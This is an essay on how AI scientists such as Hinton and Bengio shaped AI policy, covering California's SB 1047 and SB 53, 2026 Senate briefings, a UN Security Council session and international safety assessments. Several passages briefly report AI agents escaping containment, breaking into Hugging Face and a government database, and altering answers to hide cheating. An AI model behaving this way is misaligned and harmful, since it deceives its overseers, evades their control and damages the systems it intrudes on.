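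Congress never enacted the framework, but the two senators kept working on the subject. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. The hearing may well have helped keep them interested, but by 2025 they had also heard from company executives, former employees and worried parents, so nobody could say how much of their interest was due to the two professors' testimony.

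### SB 1047 in California

The scientists had an actual bill to argue over in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

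Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's SB 1047 mostly in writing. In August 2024, they and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They argued that it would require little of the companies beyond what they had already promised to do voluntarily.

The opponents were about as eminent. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which neural networks first performed strongly in 2012. She wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities and small firms that depend on openly released models, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers and so might stop releasing models openly. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's first deep-learning team, thought it was a basic mistake to regulate a technology rather than its uses. An electric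 motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and nobody holds the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. LeCun predicted terrible consequences for AI research. He worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and Li had a new company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against it.

Only part of this dispute was about the science of AI. Li's point about open models is partly technical, and she was right that a developer loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. The final bill addressed much of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Ng's motor analogy is less convincing than it looks, because a motor has no aims of its own, and Hinton and Bengio fear a system that might. But whether a state should place duties on the maker or the user is a question for lawyers and economists at least as much as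 for computer scientists.

Anthropic's influence on the bill's text is easier to trace than any laureate's. In July the company sent Wiener a list of changes it wanted, including that the state should not be able to punish a developer for poor precautions before any harm had happened. In August Wiener narrowed the attorney general's powers along these lines, dropped a planned new regulator and acknowledged Anthropic's suggestions. In their letter, the scientists had asked legislators to pass the bill and requested no changes, so the text wouldn't show whether they had persuaded anyone.

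It is also hard to tell from the votes whether the scientists influenced legislators. The state senate passed the first version by 32 to 1 in May, before the scientists' joint letter. In late August the assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the senate by 30 to 9. Democrats, Wiener's party, held large majorities in both houses. Support in the senate fell slightly over the summer, as scientists spoke up on both sides.

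Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that they set strict standards for even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

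Newsom's point about how a system is used is close to Ng's. His point about small models is very different from LeCun's position because it implies that the bill covered too little. A governor who believed all of it would have asked the legislature for a broader law. Newsom had spoken more plainly two weeks earlier, when he told a technology conference that he had to distinguish between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and couldn't solve for everything. He also worried about a chilling effect on California's AI industry. Several members of Congress from his own party had urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful of them, had cited Li's standing as a scientist when she announced her opposition.

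Newsom's veto is poor evidence that he found LeCun's science better than Hinton's. Each side had eminent researchers, so he could decide on other grounds and cite respectable scientists either way. Li's influence is easier to trace in what he did next. On the day of the veto, he announced that she and two other academics would help the state work out a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, around these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

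| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties for firms with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow one | The same |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
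| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fines | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements that companies tell the public what they are doing, but dropped the provisions that would have let the state stop them. It also kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, but added a revenue test. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have.

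SB 53 also retained the concern that Hinton and Bengio had argued for. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, alongside help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. In 2022 hardly any legislator would have thought of writing loss of control into a statute. The three scientists deserve some credit, since they had done more than almost anyone to make the idea respectable. But they influenced the law through Wiener, who was already convinced, and through a report whose best-known author had opposed them.

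### Hinton's meetings with American lawmakers in 2026

Hinton met state lawmakers in Chicago in July 2026. They were a sensible audience for him because California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, while Congress had passed none. Evidence that he influenced legislation would be a bill that one of them later wrote or amended for reasons he had given, not the meeting itself.

Hinton's next meeting was in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders had invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing on what the senator called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The other guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, whom Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, describes as an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra was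 a good choice because she could tell senators about a particular case whose possible importance Hinton could explain.

The briefing took place at the Capitol on 16 September. *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026) reports that Hinton said as he left that perhaps one year remained to set limits. Three weeks later, in an interview summarised in Huxiu's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), he said that one or two years were left to prepare regulation. He did not mean that disaster would follow when that time ran out. Both figures are rough guesses, and a senator who heard the first should not treat it as a calculated deadline.

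Private briefings let politicians ask elementary questions without looking foolish on television. But they leave no transcript, so the public knows about this one mainly from Hinton and the people who arranged it. According to Huxiu, Hinton said the briefing left him slightly more hopeful about the political system, but he thought the senators who chose to come were already more concerned than the rest of Congress. He particularly liked an idea raised at the meeting, that developers should have to show a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do. If a senator suggested it, the politicians also influenced Hinton.

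The dates also count against giving Hinton much credit for what Congress was doing, because lawmakers were already acting before his briefing at the Capitol. By 4 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Its maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). By 11 September, a growing number of other lawmakers wanted new rules in response to warnings from two researchers at Anthropic (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). A senator who came to the briefing undecided or opposed to regulation, and backed a bill afterwards, would be better evidence of Hinton's influence.

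At a public hearing two weeks later, Hawley, now chairing a different subcommittee, called Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gives the text of his opening statement and links to a recording and a longer written version. He told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Unlike Hinton, Kokotajlo has no Turing Award, but anyone can read exactly what he predicted and check it in 2029, which isn't possible for what Hinton told the senators in private.

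### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

Bengio's largest audience that month was the UN Security Council, which has 15 members and can make decisions that bind all states. The Council's presidency changes every month, and the country that holds it chooses much of the Council's business. Earlier meetings suggest that it also chooses which scientists speak. Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The scientists at the American meeting were LeCun and Li, whom the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked for their briefings in his statement, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. Less than three months earlier, Newsom had vetoed the bill that both had opposed. Security Council Report's *High-Level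 Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio as a speaker for the AI debate that South Korea wanted as the main event of its presidency in September 2025. France called him to speak in September 2026.

That session was the first the Council had devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the subject belonged before a body concerned with war and peace because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Bengio shared the briefing with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had also been expected, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).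 Neither spoke, so the Council heard from none of the companies that train China's leading models.

Bengio began with the summer's incidents, saying that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide that they were cheating, and that independent experts had confirmed this. He then said that "the dangers are real and imminent". His account of the incidents was well supported, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published accounts of the break-in. But "imminent" is a forecast, and the experts did not confirm it by confirming what the agents did in July. An ambassador could easily have missed the shift from report to forecast, since Bengio made both claims within seconds and with the same authority.

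All four speakers wanted governments to agree on how to report AI incidents, but they differed on what should happen before one. Bengio asked the Council to agree that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would need a licence and insurance, and would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and then that it was safe to deploy, so somebody would need the power to refuse them permission.

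Altman came close to the same principle. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He asked governments for milder measures: common standards for measuring what models can do, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to examine frontier models and verify one another's promises, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

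The two executives asked for measurement and cooperation, while Bengio, the professor, asked for a body that could stop them. A listener could fairly suspect self-interest, but Amodei's proposals also suited the Council better. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so a plan that starts with what all five might accept is more likely to lead to an agreed text. Bengio's plan would do more if governments adopted it, but they were much less likely to do so.

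Altman and Bengio also disagreed about who was to blame. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio responded to the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could by saying "They can," but advised governments not to count on companies doing so.

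Delangue ran the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, and he drew a different lesson from the attack than Bengio did. He thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He asked for compulsory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions and for wider use of open-source tools. He also warned against fear and science-fiction imagery. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, did use such imagery, comparing the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

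### How the governments replied

Britain gave the warmest reply. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". In ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, "them" refers to the heads of the AI companies, not to Bengio. Miliband was impressed that they had said starkly that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. This warning surprised him more from an executive than it would have from a professor, or at least was more useful in his speech. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an earlier version of the agency's report, quotes Altman and Amodei but does not mention Bengio.

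Miliband said that Britain would make the control of AI central to its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Bengio's speech can't have prompted this promise, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already told the General Assembly that Britain would use the presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. Bengio told the Council that he was encouraged by what many leaders had said that week. He may have influenced British thinking through his years as an adviser, since Britain had asked him in 2023 to lead the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, but the speech would have added little to that influence.

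China agreed with Bengio that AI needs international rules but differed, at least in emphasis, on their purpose. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted AI to be governed mainly through the UN, with more say for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He asked states to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that humans must always have the final decision over military uses of AI. But he defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, encouraged open-source models, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. He said any country could join a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai.

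None of this commits China to licensing its own laboratories or to proving that a system is safe before training it. Open-source release is also hard to reconcile with Bengio's demand, since nobody can withdraw a licence from a model that anyone can download. Fu's complaint about small circles would apply to any group of willing states that set rules without Beijing, so it also affects what Britain can do.

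Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the whole idea for the United States. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", nor a reason for new structures of global governance. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him as saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He did not dispute Bengio's account of the incidents, so the two hardly disagreed about the scientific evidence. Someone can accept every fact in Bengio's speech and still refuse to let an international body decide what American companies may build.

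Kratsios had little freedom to say anything else. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios had also given the Council much the same answer a year earlier, as the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts with approval. Between the two Septembers, AI agents had broken into real companies and the heads of two leading laboratories had come to the Council to ask for controls. The American position did not change in response, so another speech by Bengio was unlikely to change it.

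Russia agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). That would rule out most of what Bengio wanted from independent experts. Two permanent members had thus rejected binding international limits, one openly and the other in effect, and either could have vetoed a resolution.

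The meeting was a briefing, at which members made statements but did not vote. The Council has rarely gone further on AI. At the end of 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a non-binding joint statement on AI, discussed in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

Government attention to AI has grown. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Bengio's campaigning may have contributed to the increase, but so did ChatGPT, the race between the United States and China, and the incidents involving AI. On the day of the Council meeting, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which his government could recognize as a problem without a scientist's warning.

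Britain has kept to its plan. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Bengio has argued for a very similar principle since 2023. Whether it leads to rules will depend on other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the support of the United States and China.

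The United States and China made some progress on incident reporting in September. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal on incidents among the week's results. The deal resembles the reporting system that Bengio and the three executives all requested, but Bessent had announced the talks before any of them addressed the Council.

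## Advising governments and campaigning at the same time

When Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing in September 2026, he was chairing one international assessment of the science of AI and co-chairing another. Neither is supposed to recommend policies. In October 2025, he had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A minister who reads one of his assessments might reasonably wonder whether it describes the evidence fairly or was written to support the licensing its chair already wants.

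### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles an expert can take, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat. A *pure scientist* explains the basics of nutrition and leaves the visitor to apply them. A *science arbiter* answers the factual questions the visitor asks, such as which restaurants serve fish. An *issue advocate* tries to steer the visitor to one restaurant. An *honest broker* gives the visitor a guide to every restaurant in town and lets the visitor choose.

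Pielke argues that an expert's right role depends on whether people agree about what they want and whether the relevant facts are fairly certain. People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so once they learn its path, they know what to do. Pielke calls this "tornado politics", and the roles of pure scientist and arbiter suit it well. In "abortion politics", by contrast, more facts would not produce agreement because the two sides disagree about values. When values conflict or the facts are very uncertain, an expert who wants to help with the decision has to argue for one option or set out several.

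Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he warns against "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as though the science required it. This hides a disagreement about values that citizens ought to be debating. It also gives opponents of the policy a reason to attack the science, since they have been told that the policy follows from it.

AI policy differs from tornado politics in two ways, even though almost nobody wants to lose control of AI. People can see a tornado, while estimates of the risk from AI are, by Hinton's own account, guesses. People also want different things. Someone with an incurable disease may accept more risk for faster medical research than a healthy person would, and a government that fears its rivals may accept more than one that doesn't. By Pielke's test, then, a scientist who wants to influence AI policy should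 be either an open advocate or an honest broker.

Pielke thinks it is hard for an individual to be an honest broker, and that a committee with varied views has a better chance. Bengio roughly follows this advice, since he publishes assessments with large groups and argues for licensing under his own name. But he also leads those groups, so the two roles are not fully separate.

### Values inside the evidence

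Pielke's scheme depends on experts being able to separate facts from values well enough to hand over the facts. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that they can't do this completely. Evidence is never conclusive, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough before making a claim, and that should depend on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. One of her examples concerns dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the tissue was hard to classify. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer could lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out could let people be poisoned.

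A little arithmetic shows how this works for a warning. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. Warning is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose two scientists agree that *p* is 20%. One thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 10% and she warns. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he keeps quiet. A listener who sees only who warned would think they disagreed about the evidence.

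The standard reply, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is that scientists should report the probability and let others apply the threshold. That works for a weather forecast but poorly for loss of control, because nobody can calculate a probability, and a verbal summary such as "plausible" or "may lead to catastrophe" already includes a threshold.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, reached a related conclusion from case studies of scientific advisers to American regulatory agencies. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she found that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins. Calling a question scientific is partly a claim about who should decide it. On this view, a panel that describes its work as strictly scientific is taking a position on what politicians may dispute.

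These are good objections to the idea of value-free advice, but they don't refute most of Pielke's practical distinction. Douglas herself says that values may legitimately affect how much evidence a scientist demands, which she calls an *indirect role*, but should not serve as reasons to believe a claim. That would be a *direct role*, which amounts to wishful thinking or, in the case of AI, believing a claim out of fear.

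Another test of a sentence is whether somebody with the opposite political preferences could accept it on the same evidence. Bengio and an opponent of all regulation could both accept that developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, but only Bengio could accept that governments should license those developers. "This may lead to catastrophic outcomes" lies in between, because people who agree on everything else may still want different amounts of evidence before they sign it.

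### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the assessment that Bengio chairs. He delivered the interim version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and describes it in his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. More than 70 experts contributed, including 32 nominated by governments and international bodies and 26 senior advisers with a range of views. He says the report made no policy recommendations "as requested", so the restriction came from the governments.

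The first full edition followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. An interim update came out in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition, which runs to 220 pages, came out in February 2026. The British government did not formally determine the conclusions, but it commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

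Governments help choose who reviews the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but have no power to approve it. The report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The report's list of contributors specifies that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular regulatory approach. The writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content.

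This protects the report from a government that wants an awkward finding removed, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the writers and their chair. At a February 2026 panel discussion, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio said that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a group is needed so that its members can catch one another making statements they couldn't defend. But a group can only catch a bias that some of its members don't share, so the nominated experts from countries with very different interests in AI are probably a better check than more researchers from Bengio's own field.

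The 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister can learn from this that the field does not agree on the chair's fear. She can't learn from it how many experts hold each position or which of them have the better arguments, so it gives her only limited help in deciding what to do.

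Bengio holds the report to a demanding standard. At the same discussion, he said that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are "totally sure about". Douglas would point out that a report that leaves out every uncertain danger will miss some real ones. Bengio evidently knows this, because he often speaks of an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. He therefore requires less certainty in his speeches than in his reports. His warning to the Security Council that the dangers are "imminent" would presumably not have met the standard he sets for his co-writers.

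### Findings that resemble advice

A report's choice of subject can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate. The chair's office describes this one as focusing on risks and ways to reduce them, while acknowledging that AI has immense potential benefits. The report was commissioned with that focus, but a minister who wants to weigh AI's risks against its benefits will need other sources on the benefits.

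Describing a remedy is also hard to separate from recommending it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, praised it at the February discussion for staying within its mandate, then said that its sections end with "some nods to policy", which she thought it did well. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, says the 2026 edition recommends several layers of protection, including tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, whereas the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) says the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

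Both summaries are defensible. It is a technical judgement that incident reports would produce useful evidence, and a policy recommendation that governments should require them. But Bengio asked the Security Council for incident reporting, so an official who has read in his report that it is good practice will find the request familiar. This falls short of stealth advocacy, because the argument for incident reporting is made openly and doesn't depend on who chairs the report.

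Bengio suggested in February going a step further while keeping the rule. Scientists, economists and social scientists would draw up reasonable policy options and set out the likely consequences of each, including doing nothing, without saying which to choose. That role is almost exactly Pielke's honest broker, whereas the present report is closer to a science arbiter.

A list of options would be more useful to a minister than another account of the evidence, but it would be harder to keep neutral because someone has to decide which options are reasonable. If the list included licensing, compulsory audits and a pause, but left out faster development or wider release of open models, its authors would already have made much of the minister's choice. A panel that included LeCun, or someone with similar views, would be more likely to notice such omissions.

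### Marking the change of role

Bengio tries to tell audiences which role he is speaking in. He did so twice in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the release of the 2026 report. He said as an AI researcher, not as chair, that an international agreement was in the rational interest of many countries. He switched roles again to answer "I really don't know" when the interviewer asked whether anyone would solve the alignment problem before AI transforms the world.

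This is good practice, but it works only if journalists report the distinction. *Transformer*'s readers follow AI policy closely. A shorter news story would probably call him the chair of the International AI Safety Report, because that is why readers should care what he thinks, and then quote his opinion about an agreement. Being chair gives his advocacy extra weight even when he says it shouldn't.

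He doesn't always keep the roles separate either. In the same interview, apparently as chair, he said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is at least a hint that they should act. In July 2026 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quoted him, as co-chair of the UN panel, saying that the world needs "a coordinated international and democratic approach" to AI. That is a recommendation to governments, and although few would find it shocking, the United States government rejects it.

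Campaigning could also bias the assessment. Someone who has publicly asked for a prohibition would be embarrassed to sign a report concluding that the danger was small. Bengio could answer that many people with different views would have to go along with any distortion, and that the reports record views he doesn't hold. These answers are reasonable, but having a co-chair who disagreed with him about loss of control would address the concern better.

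### What happened at the IPCC

Both of Bengio's assessments take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC relies on volunteer authors to assess published research and does no research of its own. Its principles require reports to be neutral on policy, though they may cover the scientific and economic factors that bear on particular policies.

Government delegates must approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, and diplomats sometimes press for softer wording, but governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. The governments behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, have not committed themselves to its text in this way.

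Rajendra Pachauri also expressed a personal view on climate targets while he chaired the IPCC. In August 2009 a reporter asked him whether he supported a campaign to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million. He replied that as chairman he could not take a position, because the IPCC makes no recommendations, but that as a human being he fully supported the goal. Campaigners were delighted, and they valued his endorsement because he ran the IPCC.

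A year later the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after critics had found errors in its 2007 report. The reviewers noted complaints that IPCC leaders had seemed to advocate particular policies, and warned that this could only hurt the IPCC's credibility. They wanted guidelines on how its leaders should speak in public and a policy on conflicts of interest. By that standard Bengio's advocacy is a bigger risk than Pachauri's was, because Pachauri answered a question about a target, while Bengio has signed petitions, asked for licences and founded an organisation that works on the problem.

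Bengio takes a different lesson from the IPCC. At the press conference for the UN panel's first report, an AFP journalist said that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem without success, and many had then begun to tell governments what to do. Bengio answered, according to the UN's automatic transcript, that truth and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. People with experience of that process had advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart. He added that outside the UN, he and many colleagues were very active in policy because they thought scientists' voices mattered there.

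He wants the panel's work to be separate from advocacy but sees no need for its members to avoid advocacy themselves. A judge would have to give up one of the two roles, but scientific assessment requires people who know the field, and most of them have opinions about what governments should do with it. A rule that excluded everyone with a public position on AI would also exclude LeCun.

### The UN panel

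The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after their appointment. The panel writes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and does not cover military uses of AI.

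The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss what to do. Bengio told reporters that keeping the panel separate from the Dialogue is practical, because a panel that recommended policies would become politicised and find it harder to supply evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that avoiding prescriptions made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

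Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the UN's record of the session. The Inquirer quotes an American diplomat as saying that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected that the selection had not been transparent. The panel had published nothing at that point, so the United States can't have been objecting to its neutrality, and careful wording won't win over a government that opposes the institution itself.

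The panel's members come from 37 countries and include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. Their first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN, 2026), took about a month and a half and came out on 1 July. The UN (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The members affirm a broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point. As with the International AI Safety Report, the writers had full discretion over the text, so no government approved it.

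Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that forty people who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If that is right, ministers can rely more on the panel's warnings than on its co-chair's, but they should expect the panel to leave out some dangers that many of its members believe in. The report does state that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks may lead to catastrophe.

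It does more than restate Bengio's case. The members list subjects on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps people without state backing make biological weapons. They devote a page to openly released models, describing the benefits for farming and medicine in poorer countries before warning that nobody can recall a model after its release. A supporter of open models could agree with most of that page.

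Some passages still come close to recommendations. The members call regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describe a UN platform as a promising way to hold it. UN appointees have an obvious interest in that idea. Ressa told reporters that the report's strongest claim about the direction of governance was that it should shift from removing harmful content to changing the systems that spread it. This is a policy preference, and it concerns disinformation, which is Ressa's field and not Bengio's.

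The co-chairs also published a "personal message" alongside the report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as writing that competition is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The report's summary contains nothing as strong. Labelling the message as personal was honest, but the UN put it on the same web page as the report, where readers could easily take it for the panel's own conclusion.

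Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. He thinks institutions that fail to keep this balance lose their authority.

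In September 2026 the panel's independence came under attack from another side. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an investigation that found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Some people fund both AI companies and warnings about them. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was one of LawZero's first donors and also led an early investment in Anthropic. A sceptic could therefore suspect the panel of going easy on the companies or of exaggerating the danger, and disclosing the ties does not show which effect, if any, they had.

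### Whether advocacy costs credibility

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect the public to trust them less for it. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this expectation in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest version, he reported a recent finding. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he endorsed a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear power stations.

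The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups and fell only when he called for more nuclear power. None of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a whole. Endorsing limits on coal did not measurably lower his credibility, so simply endorsing a policy can't explain the drop in the nuclear case. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or may not have expected a climate scientist to support it. The experiment tested only two specific policies, so it can't show which explanation is right.

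The finding of no harm also has limits. With six groups of about 206 people, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation between any two groups, so it could have missed a smaller loss of credibility. It also measured the effect of only one post. A scientist who campaigns for years might lose credibility gradually, which no experiment of this kind would detect.

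Later studies suggest that the topic and the policy matter a great deal. Lindsey Beall and colleagues, several of them from the same team, varied both in *Controversy matters* (2017), which showed readers a scientist speaking about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Part of the effect depended on the motive readers saw, and it helped if they thought he wanted to serve the public.

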